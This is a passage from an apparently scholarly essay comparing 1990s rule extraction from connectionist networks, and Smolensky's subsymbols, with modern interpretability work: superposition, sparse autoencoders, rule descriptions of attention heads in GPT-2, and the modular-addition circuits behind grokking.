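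This is sound advice for anyone who only needs predictions, but an exact rule that could replace a network can still explain it. The four-state automaton that Blair and Pollack found is almost certainly exact for their network, and we can learn a great deal about the network from it.

Rudin then argues that if an explanation agrees with the model in 90% of cases, it is wrong in the other 10%. If we don't know whether a particular explanation is correct, she says, we can't trust it, and so we can't trust the model either. But anyone who has both the rule and the network can run them on the same case and withhold the explanation if their outputs differ. The network's record on new cases may also give us reason to trust it.

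The last step is much harder to answer, because it applies even where the rules and the network agree. Rudin imagines a model that uses age and criminal record to predict whether someone will be arrested again after leaving prison. Both inputs are correlated with race in the data Rudin has worked with, so a second model could mimic the first quite accurately with a rule that predicts arrest because a person is black, even though the first model never uses race.

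Rudin thinks something like this happened when the news organisation ProPublica analysed COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use in parole and bail decisions. ProPublica fitted a simple linear model to the program's scores, found that race mattered in that model, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. According to Rudin, COMPAS seems to be nonlinear, and may depend on race only through race's correlations with age and criminal history.

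Rudin would call approximate rules "summaries of predictions", and recommends using readable models from the start. Three rules about age and past crimes predict new arrests as accurately as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 pieces of information. The engineers who extracted rules from networks in the 1990s could have used a readable model instead, provided it was accurate enough for their task. This doesn't help with Smolensky's question, because a psychologist trying to understand intuition can't replace it with something simpler.

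### Right answers by different methods

Psychologists face a second gap, between the network and the person. In *Networks and Theories*, McCloskey (1991) argues that connectionist networks are neither theories of human cognition nor simulations of theories, although they may help people develop theories. In Berkeley's account of the argument, this conclusion follows if nobody can interpret trained networks in detail.

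The rough reasoning behind that condition is that a network that does what people do shows one way of doing it, but there are usually others. To learn whether people do it the network's way, we need to know what that way is, and we can't see it from a list of weights.

Berkeley illustrates the second step with multiplication. Schoolchildren multiply digit by digit, but pocket calculators, according to Berkeley, repeatedly halve one number and double the other. For 13 × 12, halving 13 gives the sequence 13, 6, 3, 1 (dropping remainders), and doubling 12 gives 12, 24, 48, 96. The calculator then adds the doubled numbers paired with odd numbers in the first sequence: 12 + 48 + 96 = 156. Pylyshyn calls two systems weakly equivalent if they share only their answers, and strongly equivalent if they also use the same method.

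Two methods that give the same answers can still differ in how long they take. With halving and doubling, 15 × 12 requires adding four numbers, while 16 × 12 requires no adding, because halving 16 gives an odd number only at the last step. A child using the usual school method finds the two problems about equally hard. Someone who timed the answers could therefore tell the methods apart without seeing the steps.

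In *Connectionist Modelling and Cognitive Psychology*, Coltheart describes how hard it is to tell whether a trained network uses one procedure or two. His own theory was that people read aloud by two routes, using stored pronunciations for irregular words like "yacht" and general spelling rules for made-up words like "slint". Plaut and McClelland trained a network that they said could read both kinds with a single procedure. They then had to check whether it had developed two routes after all, so they looked for hidden units that specialised in irregular words and found none. But the network had 100 hidden units and about 700 irregular words to learn, so it could not have given each word its own unit. The number of hidden units was an arbitrary choice, and Coltheart suspects that a different number might have led to a different result. Training also starts from random weights, which may determine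 which of several solutions the network finds.

Berkeley's partial answer is to train many networks. If they all come to rely on the same properties of the input, psychologists have a good hypothesis to test on people.

Another reply is that the explanation need not come from reading the weights. Goldsmith (1998) cites Mark Seidenberg's 1993 distinction between descriptive theories, which organise the data about one ability, and explanatory ones, which rest on general principles. On this view, rules for the past tense describe what the network does, and the principles of learning explain why it does it. McMillan and Smolensky's fitted weightings give a small example. In the first ten rounds of training, the network saw only ten common verbs, eight of them irregular, and the irregular matrices had by far the larger share in the fit. When many regular verbs were added in round 11, the balance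 quickly shifted. With the matrices trained only on their own classes, the irregular share settled at 0.37 of the regular one. The change in the training verbs, rather than any list of past-tense rules, explains the shift.

This reply is right about how an ability develops, but it is less useful for explaining why the finished network gave a particular answer, because the same learning principles apply to every network trained this way.

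### Idealisation

Physicists explain things with statements they know are not exactly true. The textbook formula for a pendulum makes the time of a swing depend only on its length and on gravity, but this is exact only in the limit of very small swings. The formula is about 0.2% out for a pendulum that swings 10 degrees to each side, and about 7% out for 60 degrees. It still explains the pendulum's motion, because physicists can use the mechanics it is derived from to work out when it fails and by how much. Smolensky defended rules in the same way, comparing them to Newton's laws in a quantum world.

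McClelland (2009), in *The Place of Modeling in Cognitive Science*, argues that simplification is essential to understanding. He retells a story by Borges about mapmakers who make their maps more and more detailed until they are as big as the town and useless. A rule set that reproduced all 211,600 weights of the past-tense network would be useless in the same way, because it would be as detailed as the network itself.

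McClelland's own early work illustrates both the benefits and the drawbacks of simplifying. He showed that a model with continuous, overlapping stages could reproduce a pattern that psychologists had thought required discrete stages, in which two changes to a task add separate delays to people's reaction times. To get this result, he assumed that signals only travel forwards and add up linearly. Some of these simplifications later caused problems. McClelland also warns that a good fit never proves that a model gives the true explanation, and that a poor fit may have causes other than the model's central idea.

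In *Scientific Models, Connectionist Networks, and Cognitive Science*, Green (2001) discusses Jon Opie's defence of connectionism, which compared networks to models with frictionless surfaces. Green accepts idealisation only if modellers eventually add back what they left out, and doubts that connectionists can do so because they don't say whether their units stand for neurons, concepts or something else.

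Rules extracted from a network are easier to check, because the network's weights still contain everything the rules leave out. For example, when Towell and Shavlik reduce a unit to an n-of-m rule, anyone can use the original weights to work out which combinations of inputs the rule gets wrong, if any, and why.

A rule that holds "in 95% of cases" has no such backing. Green cites a comparable case from the philosopher Nancy Cartwright, in which a standard model of a laser includes a box labelled "damping". The box makes the equations give the right results, but the model includes no mechanism for the damping.

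### Two networks with the same fidelity

Knowing where a rule fails is still not enough, as an example with two inputs shows. Network A outputs the value of x2, while the rule outputs the value of x1. Among 1,000 cases, both inputs are on in 475, both are off in 475, and they differ in 50. The rule agrees with the network in 950 cases, so its fidelity is 95%, but it is wrong in all 50 cases where the inputs differ. The 95% measures how often x1 and x2 agree in the data. If they agreed in 60% of cases, fidelity would fall to 60%, although neither the rule nor the network had changed.

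Network B outputs the value of x1 but reverses its answer when a third input, x3, is on. x3 is on in 5% of cases, independently of the other inputs. The same rule has the same fidelity to both networks, but the networks behave differently when we deliberately change the inputs.

| Comparison of the rule "the answer is x1" with the network | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cases | 95% | 95% |
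| Only cases where x1 and x2 differ | 0% | 95% |
| After flipping x1 in every case | 5% | 95% |
| After flipping x2 in every case | 5% | 95% |

For network B, the rule is a good idealisation. It identifies the input that drives the answer, and x3 is an outside disturbance that we can add to the rule as an exception. For network A, we can also say exactly where and why the rule fails. It fails when the inputs differ, because the network uses x2. But once we know that, we have no reason to keep the rule. The defence from idealisation must therefore also require that the rule fails because of something it leaves out, not because it identifies the wrong cause.

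Rudin's prison example has the structure of network A, with race as x1, and age and criminal record as x2. Rudin is right that high fidelity doesn't make such a rule an explanation. But it doesn't follow that an approximate rule can never explain a network, as one does for network B.

Guest and Martin (2023), in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, find a related mistake in current neuroscience. Researchers often argue that a network works like the brain because its responses match human data. They seldom draw the opposite conclusion when the network fails in ways people don't, for example by labelling a slightly altered picture of a panda as a gibbon. Guest and Martin conclude that a match is necessary but not sufficient. This means that the 5% of cases where an extracted rule and a network disagree deserve at least as much study as the 95% where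 they agree.

### Testing the rules of the 1990s

The example suggests three tests for an extracted rule. The first is whether the rule still matches the network on inputs that separate the features it mentions from those that usually accompany them. The second is whether the network's output changes as the rule predicts when we change only the features it mentions, and stays the same when we change the features it omits. The third is whether we can predict where the rule will fail because of what it omits. Until these tests have been done, a rule with only a fidelity score is a summary of the network's behavior rather than an explanation of it.

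Craven and Shavlik's trees for congressional votes are summaries by this standard. Their fidelity was high, but because members mostly vote with their party, one vote can easily substitute for another, as x1 does for x2. A tree might test the budget vote while the network depends more on the education vote. Flipping single votes in the records and rerunning the tree and the network would show whether this happens.

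Towell and Shavlik's n-of-m rules do better. For a single unit, a calculation with the original weights answers all three questions. For a whole network, Towell and Shavlik know the general cause of the errors, but the rules don't show which inputs will produce them. Thrun's rules are proved to hold for every combination of inputs within their ranges.

The logic network is the clearest test case. Its apparent rule for modus ponens lacks one of the textbook rule's conditions, but the two rules should give the same answers on the training problems, so measuring fidelity on those problems can't show which one the network follows. A single new problem on which the rules disagree would be better evidence than a hundred more like the training problems. Medler and colleagues likewise tested the labels for hidden units by removing units from a similar network.

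Omlin and Giles's automata are a mixed case. If the networks make errors because their states drift, an automaton could be a good idealisation that leaves out drift as a disturbance. But this explanation doesn't predict which long strings a network will get wrong. Predicting that would require measuring the drift in the trained network and calculating when it carries the state across a boundary, as Smolensky proposed to do for the bouncing thermostat.

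## Polysemantic neurons and superposition compared with subsymbols

Researchers often find units in large networks that respond to several unrelated features, which they call polysemantic neurons. The third unit in the table of chimpanzees and onions was a small example, because it was on for both. Such units make rules hard to write, since "chimpanzee or onion" is not a very useful term. But the network may contain usable terms in another form. According to one widely used hypothesis, the meaningful parts of a network are directions that run across many units, and a single unit responds to unrelated features because it belongs to many directions at once.

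### More features than dimensions

We can treat a layer's activations as a point in a space with one dimension for each unit. A feature may correspond to a direction in that space. With two units, for example, the direction (2, 1) means that the first unit is twice as active as the second. Only two directions in a plane can be at right angles to each other, but any number can overlap. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks use overlapping directions to encode more features than they have dimensions.

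The earliest version of this idea known to Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) comes from Arora and colleagues, who studied word embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for words in language programs. Arora and colleagues suggested that the list for a word with several senses might be a sum of the lists for the separate senses. *Toy Models of Superposition*, the 2022 paper, added a demonstration in small networks whose features the researchers knew in advance.

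The experiment squeezes a list of features, x, through a narrow layer, h, and tries to recover it:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of W is the direction for one feature. To read a feature back, the network takes the dot product of h with that feature's direction, adds a constant and sets negative results to zero. In the randomly generated data, each feature is zero with a fixed probability, called its sparsity, and otherwise takes a value between 0 and 1. Training minimizes the difference between x′ and x, with more weight on features that the researchers marked as important.

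When the features were not sparse, a network with five dimensions for 20 features stored only the five most important. A version without the cut at zero did the same however sparse the features were. With the cut, the network stored more than five features once they became sparse, often in pairs that pointed in opposite directions. Other networks learned to compute with features as well as store them, using 40 hidden units to approximate the absolute values of 100 sparse features.

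### Three features in two dimensions

For example, three features can be represented by three directions at 120 degrees to one another. Elhage and colleagues expect this triangle to be the best arrangement when the features are equally important and equally sparse. Each direction has length 1 and a dot product of −0.5 with each of the others, so a feature at full strength subtracts 0.5 from each of the other two features' readings.

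| Features that are on | Readings | After cutting negatives to zero |
|---|---|---|
| first | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| first and second | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| all three | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When one feature is active, the network recovers it exactly. When two are active, each reads 0.5 instead of 1, and when all three are active, they cancel out. The encoding therefore works well only if features seldom occur together. Suppose each feature is either 0 or 1 and is active independently of the others. The alternative to the triangle is to give two features their own dimensions and always guess the third feature's average value.

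| How often each feature is on | Inputs with two or more on, out of those with any on | Average squared error, triangle | Average squared error, two features stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 57% | 0.56 | 0.25 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.017 | 0.09 |
| 1% | 1% | 0.00015 | 0.0099 |

The triangle is better when each feature is on less than a third of the time, and it is nearly exact at 1%. Elhage and colleagues found that trained networks also switch abruptly between ignoring a feature, storing it in superposition and giving it a dimension of its own.

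Their absolute-value networks also reproduced a pattern that researchers had already seen in language models. Many units had one feature with a large weight and others with small weights, so anyone who looked only at a unit's strongest activations would give it a clean label and miss the unrelated features behind the weaker ones. This similarity is suggestive evidence that superposition occurs in language models too, though Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear which of their results carry over to real networks.

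### Two meanings of "distributed"

Chris Olah (2023) argues in *Distributed Representations: Composition & Superposition* that the older term "distributed representation" covers two different things. In composition, separate features combine to describe an item, as "green" and "square" do. In superposition, unrelated items share the same units. Olah borrows an example from the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe, in which a network has to represent four shapes in four colours, making 16 items.

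| Code | Units needed | What a unit stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Local | 16 | one coloured shape |
| Compositional | 8 | one colour or one shape |
| Dense | 4 | nothing in particular |

The dense code numbers the items from 0 to 15 in binary. It uses the fewest units, but a later unit that adds up weighted inputs can't pick out most colours or shapes from it. The compositional code makes that easy, but such a unit still can't respond to both black circles and white triangles without also responding to black triangles or white circles. The two pairs have the same total weight, so the first two items can't both be above a threshold while the other two are both below it.

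Olah argues that composition and superposition compete for the same space. Four on-off units have 16 patterns, so they can represent either four features in every combination or 16 items that never occur together, but not both. A network can mix the two strategies when most combinations of features are rare, because the unused patterns leave room for more features.

The chimpanzee example involves both composition and superposition. The useful generalisation to gorillas comes from composition, because the two units that gorillas share with chimpanzees both correspond to being an ape. Superposition causes interference, because the onion pattern shares the third chimpanzee unit and so sends 0.1 to the output for "likes onions", which means the network has also weakly learned that onions like onions.

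### Subsymbols and feature directions

Subsymbols differ from polysemantic neurons. Most of Smolensky's examples of subsymbols are smaller parts of concepts, such as "hot liquid", which is part of the concept of coffee and could also be part of the concept of tea. A polysemantic neuron need not correspond to part of any concept, since the things it responds to may have nothing in common.

There is a closer resemblance between feature directions and the patterns over many units that stand for everyday concepts in hypothesis 8b. In both views, single units don't carry concepts. A network with superposition fits the hypothesis, but so does a network without superposition whose features are merely rotated, like the one that computed "A and B" with each variable spread over two units. Elhage and colleagues note that every neuron in such a network can be extremely polysemantic even though the network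 has no more features than dimensions. Hypothesis 8b therefore leaves open whether a network contains exact, recoverable features.

The two views disagree about Smolensky's coffee example. Suppose the three directions in the triangle stand for coffee, cup and can. The pattern for a cup with coffee is then the coffee direction plus the cup direction. Subtracting the cup leaves the coffee direction, and so does subtracting the can from a can with coffee. Pylyshyn's subtraction therefore gives one pattern for coffee in every context, whereas Smolensky expected a family of overlapping patterns. Elhage and colleagues cite similar arithmetic with word embeddings, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives "queen". This arithmetic could not work if royalty had quite different patterns in men and women.

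The two views are similar on the other half of Smolensky's argument, that the interactions between patterns can usually be computed only approximately. Coffee has a fixed direction in the triangle, but its reading falls from 1 to 0.5 when a cup is present, and a rule such as "if coffee, then hot" would have to allow for that. Elhage and colleagues describe real networks as noisily simulating larger ones in which every feature has its own neuron. Rules about the imagined larger network would be approximately true of the actual one, much as Smolensky saw Newtonian mechanics as an approximation to quantum mechanics. The superposition account adds that the overlaps between directions determine the size of the error.

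Researchers still find this noise troublesome. The overlaps create effective connections between unrelated features, which Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) call interference weights in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*. They consider these connections a central issue for anyone who wants to go from explaining one answer to describing how a model works in general.

The toy networks can't show which side is right about coffee, because the researchers generated the data from definite features, much as Smolensky chose the features of his cup. There is also no agreed definition of a feature. Elhage and colleagues worked from the idea that something is a feature if a sufficiently large network would give it its own neuron, but said they weren't attached to this. They also set aside the problem of binding. Their account represents a red triangle beside a blue square as "red", "blue", "triangle"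 and "square", but the same features describe a blue triangle beside a red square. Fodor and Pylyshyn had made the same objection to representing "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally" as a set of features.

### Resemblance and influence

There is little sign that the later researchers got their ideas from Smolensky. The 57 references in an early version of the 2022 paper include Thorpe's 1989 paper, an article on distributed representations by Plate, and two papers on learning in linear networks that McClelland co-wrote. They do not include Smolensky's article or the 1986 chapter by Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart. After publication, Elhage and colleagues heard from readers about vector symbolic architectures, a family of models related to Smolensky's tensor products. Elhage and colleagues added a short note on the connection and said they did not know that work deeply.

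In a 2023 note, Olah calls distributed representation a classic idea in connectionism and neuroscience. He says he lacks comprehensive knowledge of either field and claims no novelty for the distinction he draws. Other interpretability researchers draw on earlier work. Bau's course notes, *Geometry of Distributed Representations* (2024), refer to Hinton and McClelland when contrasting local and distributed representation. *Relational Composition* (2024) argues that older proposals for building structures from vectors may hold important clues for interpretability.

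The later researchers seem to have reached a similar position mainly from their own observations of neurons, though they may have inherited some of it indirectly through the term "distributed representation". Nobody designed the toy networks to test hypothesis 8c, so their results are only indirect evidence for or against it.

### What sparse autoencoders find

Smolensky wrote in 1988 that there was no general way to tell what a network's units represent or which patterns correspond to which concepts. He proposed several remedies, including analysing the representations that networks develop in their hidden units. Sparse autoencoders are a large-scale attempt to do this.

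A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a list of activations as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Each entry is a direction. Training usually minimises

(squared distance between activations and reconstruction) + λ × (sum of the strengths of the entries used)

The first term rewards accuracy, the second rewards using few entries, and λ sets the balance between them. Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge tried this on artificial data and recovered directions almost identical to the ones they had put in. Their first attempt on a small language model was inconclusive. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues then extracted many interpretable features from a one-layer transformer in *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023).

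In the best-known result, Templeton and colleagues found millions of features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model from 2024. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) discusses the evidence for one of them, which responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. It activates for the bridge's name, for descriptions such as "the colored bridge in SF", for text in several languages and for pictures. Its strongest activations occur only when the bridge is present. When Templeton and colleagues fixed the feature at ten times its normal maximum, the model generated text that steered conversations towards the bridge and identified the model as the bridge.

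This is evidence against a general version of the coffee argument. A direction that responds to the same thing in so many contexts is close to the unique identifier that Smolensky admitted a network could have. Beckmann and Queloz also describe a feature for eyes that responds to descriptions in several languages, to the colon in a typed smiley and to lines of code that draw eyes. They think such features play the role of human concepts.

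The evidence has limits. The bridge feature may also respond weakly to similar bridges, so a rule that uses it needs a threshold. Forcing a feature to ten times its maximum activation shows that it can affect the output, but is weaker evidence of what it does in ordinary answers. A language model is also not a model of human intuition, even though Smolensky considered fluent language a product of intuition.

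### Features and the choice of dictionary

Changing the size of the dictionary changes the features it finds, which should not happen if the features belong to the network. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (Greenspan, Berman and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a smaller dictionary has one entry for scientists, and a larger one splits it into entries for Einstein, Turing and Goeppert-Mayer. Both lists can be right, just as a map of countries and a map of provinces can both be right. But the researcher chooses the scale, as Kolen's observers did when they divided up a circle.

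Rewarding a dictionary for using few entries can also lead it to add entries for combinations. Suppose a network represents coffee as (1, 0) and a cup as (0, 1), so that a cup of coffee is (1, 1). A dictionary with only these two directions uses both at strength 1, for a total of 2. A dictionary with an extra entry halfway between them, (0.71, 0.71), can use that entry alone at strength 1.41. Both reconstructions are exact, but training favors the lower total, so the dictionary may gain an entry for coffee in a cup if coffee usually comes in cups. A researcher might then conclude that coffee's representation changes with its context, although the network adds the same direction for coffee every time.

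For the same reason, two dictionaries can describe one set of activations equally well and still have different entries. It is therefore useful to train a dictionary twice from different random starting points and compare the results. An entry that appears in only one run is a poor candidate for a term in a rule about the network. Agreement between the runs is weaker evidence than it seems, though, because training favors few entries in both.

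Another way to check the method is to try it on a network that has learned nothing. *Superposition Is Not Necessary* (Yıldırım, 2026) reports that Heap and colleagues did this in 2025 and got seemingly interpretable features from transformers with random weights. Kolen had found the same problem with clusters in untrained recurrent networks. Some features may reflect patterns in the text rather than anything the network learned to compute, so interventions such as the one on the bridge feature are better evidence than a convincing label.

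A dictionary's reconstruction also seldom matches the activations perfectly, and rules about its entries can't cover the difference. That difference may be noise, but it may also contain features that are too rare for the dictionary to capture or that the method can't express.

### How many features a simple readout can separate

Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, works out when a network has enough dimensions for its features. The readout is the one from the triangle, without the cut at zero. If the directions are random and there is no noise, every reading is within ε of its true value with probability at least 1 − δ as long as

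d ≥ (2k ÷ ε²) × ln(2m ÷ δ)

where d is the number of dimensions, m the number of features and k the number active at once. Take a million features of which ten are active, an allowed error of 0.5 and a 1% chance of failure. The formula gives about 1,530 dimensions. A billion features would need only about 2,080, but 100 active features instead of ten would need about 15,300. Extra features are cheap, and extra features at the same time are expensive.

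This guarantee covers any one set of active features, chosen without regard to the directions. Vompa cites a 2026 result by Garg and colleagues that guaranteeing every possible set at once requires a number of dimensions that grows roughly with the square of k. Doubling the number of active features then roughly quadruples the dimensions required, instead of doubling them.

This difference affects whether a rule about features can be exact. If active features have the value 1, inactive features have the value 0, and every reading is off by less than 0.5, a threshold of 0.5 identifies exactly which features are active. A rule about those features can then be exact even though the readings are approximate. With the weaker guarantee, the threshold works on nearly all typical inputs, which amounts to high fidelity. An exact description would also have to cover unusual combinations, such as Vompa's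 example of "Christmas in July". Christmas and December often occur together, and their directions may overlap in a way that helps the readout, but the direction for July doesn't help in this way.

A more sophisticated readout can recover the features more accurately. In the triangle, the pattern for the first and second features together gives simple readings of 0.5 and 0.5. But the smallest non-negative amounts of the three directions that add up to that pattern are exactly 1, 1 and 0, so the pattern does contain the information. (When all three features are on, the pattern is zero and no method can distinguish it from an empty input.) Vompa argues that standard sparse autoencoders have the same limitation as the simple readout because they calculate the strength of each entry in a single step. Transformers can make step-by-step corrections, so they could pack features more densely than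 these autoencoders can unpack. Vompa proposes an autoencoder that repeatedly corrects its own estimates.

The formula assumes random directions, and Vompa's simulations also used random dictionaries. Training may arrange directions better than chance, or worse for some combinations. The results show what is possible and do not measure any particular language model.

### Features that are not single directions

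Some properties, such as the day of the week, don't suit a single direction. Sunday is as close to Monday as Monday is to Tuesday, so a network could place the seven days around a circle, which takes two dimensions. A rule could still refer to "It is Tuesday" as a region of the circle. A dictionary of single directions might instead list several entries that each cover part of the circle.

Networks could also use nonlinear codes, which a linear function cannot decode. Elhage and colleagues give a formula that packs two numbers between 0 and 1 into one. With ten steps, it stores 0.37 and 0.82 as 0.382, where the first decimal digit, 3, approximates the first number and the remaining digits, 82, give the second. They doubt that networks use such codes much, because most of a network's computation is linear and the network would have to unpack the numbers before using them.

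Researchers studied a network trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. They could recover the state of each square from its activations with a small nonlinear network but not with a linear readout, which seemed to contradict the idea that networks represent features as single directions. Olah suggested that they were looking for the wrong features. Neel Nanda then found that a linear readout worked well when it classified pieces as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than as black or white. Changing the activations along those directions changed which moves the network predicted.

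The Othello result supports definite features because it confirmed a risky prediction of the hypothesis. It also shows how a translation can fail for lack of the right vocabulary, even when the right words are as ordinary as "mine" and "yours", which weren't the first ones the researchers tried.

Other vectors may have no meaning of their own in any vocabulary. *Relational Composition* discusses networks that keep track of which things belong together by attaching the same identifying vector, or tag, to each. Giving "red" and "triangle" one tag and "blue" and "square" another solves the binding problem, but the tags describe nothing in the input or the output. A researcher who searches only for vectors with a recognisable meaning could miss the tags, and therefore the relations that many rules would need.

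### A forecasting network without superposition

Not every network seems to need superposition. Yıldırım studied PatchTST, a transformer that forecasts quantities such as electricity use, traffic and exchange rates. A version with a single narrow layer performed about as well as the published deeper versions on eight standard benchmarks. Yıldırım then trained sparse autoencoders on its hidden units, with dictionaries half, one and four times the size of the layer. If the layer represented many more features than it had units, the largest dictionary should have separated them and preserved the forecasts better than the smaller ones.

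To test this, Yıldırım replaced the layer's activations with the reconstructions and measured the change in forecasting error. The smallest and largest dictionaries differed by only 0.214% on average. The table gives three of the individual results.

| Benchmark and steps ahead | Half-size dictionary | Same size | Four times the size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather, 336 | −0.03% | −0.08% | −0.08% |
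| Electricity, 96 | +3.28% | +3.01% | +2.89% |
| Traffic, 336 | +2.99% | +1.69% | +1.23% |

The traffic result is a partial exception, since the larger dictionary removed more than half of the added error, though about two thirds of its entries were never active. On electricity, every dictionary lost something that the forecasts depended on, and using a larger one barely helped. Yıldırım also multiplied the ten most active entries by five, and the forecasts hardly changed.

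Yıldırım concludes that competitive forecasting on these benchmarks doesn't require superposition, but does not claim that forecasting networks never use it. Other researchers have found interpretable features in larger forecasting models. The result is consistent with those from the toy networks, where superposition appeared only when features were sparse. Yıldırım suggests that the benchmarks may lack the richness of language, which would also explain why very simple linear models forecast them so well.

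Although this network had little superposition, it was still hard to put into words. The dictionary entries that Yıldırım tested affected the forecasts so little that rules about them would not explain much.

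## How far language models have been described by rules

A dictionary of features supplies terms for rules, but the rules must also state how some features lead to others. For today's language models, this means describing transformers, which alternate between two kinds of step. Feedforward blocks process each token (a word or part of a word) separately, using hidden units like those of older networks, and attention moves information between tokens. An attention head scores how relevant each token so far is to the current one, turns the scores into weights that sum to 1, and adds together information from those tokens in proportion to their weights.

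### Rules for attention features

In *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) resumed the 1990s project of extracting rules from neural networks, citing the 1995 survey by Andrews and colleagues. They worked on GPT-2 small, a language model with 144 attention heads. They trained a sparse autoencoder on each head's output to list the features the head produces, and used an existing autoencoder for the features it receives.

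Two numbers calculated from the head's weights connect the features. The attention score measures how strongly a feature of the current token draws attention to a feature of an earlier one. The value score measures how much the earlier feature raises the output feature once the head attends to it. Each score counts in proportion to how active its features are:

attention to a token ∝ exp(sum of its attention scores)

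output feature = ReLU(sum over tokens of attention × value)

Friedman and colleagues derive three kinds of rule from these formulas.

| Rule | Example in GPT-2 small | How it arises |
|---|---|---|
| Skip-gram | active at "then" if "If" came earlier | "then" attends to "If", which raises the feature |
| Absence | active at "com" after "://", unless "twitter" also occurs | "twitter" draws attention away from "://" |
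| Counting | tends to be more active when "games" has occurred several times | the effect depends on how much attention all the occurrences get together |

A made-up example shows how one word can largely cancel a rule, making it what Smolensky calls a soft constraint. Suppose the attention scores are 2 for "://", 3 for "twitter" and 0 for one other token, and only "://" raises the feature, with a value of 1. Without "twitter", the feature's activity is e² ÷ (e² + 1), or 0.88. With one "twitter" it drops to 0.26, and with two to 0.15. Friedman and colleagues saw the same pattern when they added up to four copies of a distracting word to real texts.

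The input dictionary has 24,576 entries, which gives about 600 million possible pairs of features. To narrow these down, Friedman and colleagues take the 100 earlier-token features with the highest value scores and, for each, the 100 current-token features that attend to it most. They rank these 10,000 pairs either by their scores or by how much each pair affects the output feature on sample texts. The final description predicts that the output feature is active if any of the chosen pairs occurs.

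Around 100 skip-gram rules reportedly describe a majority of features well. Some features need far fewer, and "If … then" alone explains most of one feature's activity. The rules generally fit worse in higher layers, where features need more of them.

The test was fairly easy to pass because it compared the texts on which a feature was most active with random texts on which it was inactive. Random texts seldom contain near misses such as a Twitter link, so a rule that ignored "twitter" would score only slightly lower. But distractors aren't rare in ordinary text, since between 5% and 25% of the examples that fit a skip-gram rule also contained one. Even in the first layer, more than a quarter of features had an absence rule.

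The rules also leave out some of what the head does. They use only one feature per token, although an attention score adds up the effects of many features, including position. Only first-layer rules can be stated directly in words, because later layers receive tokens that feedforward blocks have already transformed.

This result is closer to a long list of exceptions than to an exact rule or a good approximation. Each attention head's output dictionary has 2,048 entries, so 100 rules per entry would come to 29 million rules across all of GPT-2 small's heads. The model's attention layers have about 28 million weights.

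### Programs in place of attention heads

Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, describe whole attention heads instead of features. They gave the language model Claude Sonnet 4 a summary of each head's strongest attention weights and asked it to write a Python program that predicts the weights from the text alone. Many of the programs that fit GPT-2 best put most of the attention on the first token, while others assign it according to grammar.

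Each program is scored by adding up the smaller of the predicted and actual attention weights for each pair of tokens, then dividing by the sum of the larger ones. If a head gives two tokens weights of 0.7 and 0.3 and the program predicts 1 and 0, the score is 0.7 ÷ 1.3, or 54%. The best programs averaged 69% on GPT-2 small, 74% on TinyLlama and 79% on Llama-3B, so the larger models were easier to describe. However, for 95.8% of GPT-2's heads, the best program was one that Claude had written for a different head, so the programs seem to capture common attention patterns more than what is peculiar to one head.

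Hayes and colleagues then replaced some heads' attention with programs, starting with the best matches. Replacing a quarter of the heads raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by as little as 16% on average. This is limited evidence that the programs capture what the heads do, because the heads easiest to replace often matter little to the model's predictions. In TinyLlama, programs did no better than deleting the heads until about a quarter of them had been replaced or deleted. In GPT-2 and Llama-3B, programs beat deletion at every level tested, which is good evidence that they capture something the models use.

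The programs are a reasonable approximation of where some heads look. What a head copies from there still depends on the network's own weights.

### A network that adds on a circle

Much closer descriptions exist for small transformers trained on mathematics. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113, as on a clock with 113 hours. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums, and it eventually got nearly all the others right.

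The algorithm they recovered turns numbers into angles. On an ordinary clock, 9 o'clock is at 270 degrees and five hours are 150 degrees. Together they make 420 degrees, which is the same direction as 60 degrees, or 2 o'clock. The network does this on several circles at once and gives each possible answer c to a + b the score

score of c = sum over k of αₖ × cos(2πk(a + b − c) ÷ 113)

where αₖ is the weight of circle k. Every cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer. With k = 1 alone, the next number along would score 0.998, which is hard to tell from 1. The network instead used k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, which put neighbouring numbers far apart on most of the circles. With equal weights, the right answer would score 5 and its neighbour about −2.

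This formula explains 95% of the variation in the network's scores. Of the 512 hidden units, 433 closely follow a simple expression with a single frequency k, and replacing their activations with the values of those expressions did not change the network's accuracy. Removing any of the five frequencies from the output seriously damaged the network's performance, but removing everything except those frequencies cut its loss, a measure of its error, by 70%.

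The last result suggests that most of what the formula leaves out is a disturbance, so the formula is a very good idealisation. The formula also shows that a description can be formal and precise without using the concepts people use for the task. A person would add the two numbers and subtract 113 if necessary, whereas the formula uses cosines.

Nanda and colleagues showed what the hidden layer computes but not how. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) explains how for related networks that add modulo 59. The hidden layer in these networks has to double an angle, and it does this with a method similar to estimating the area under a curve with rectangles. Each unit contributes one rectangle, and the total area is close to a multiple of the cosine of the doubled angle.

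More hidden units can make the rectangles narrower and the estimate more accurate. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) proves that certain idealised networks for modular addition almost surely become perfectly accurate as the number of hidden units grows without limit. Smolensky expected rules to become exact in such limits, but the proof covers constructed networks, not trained ones.

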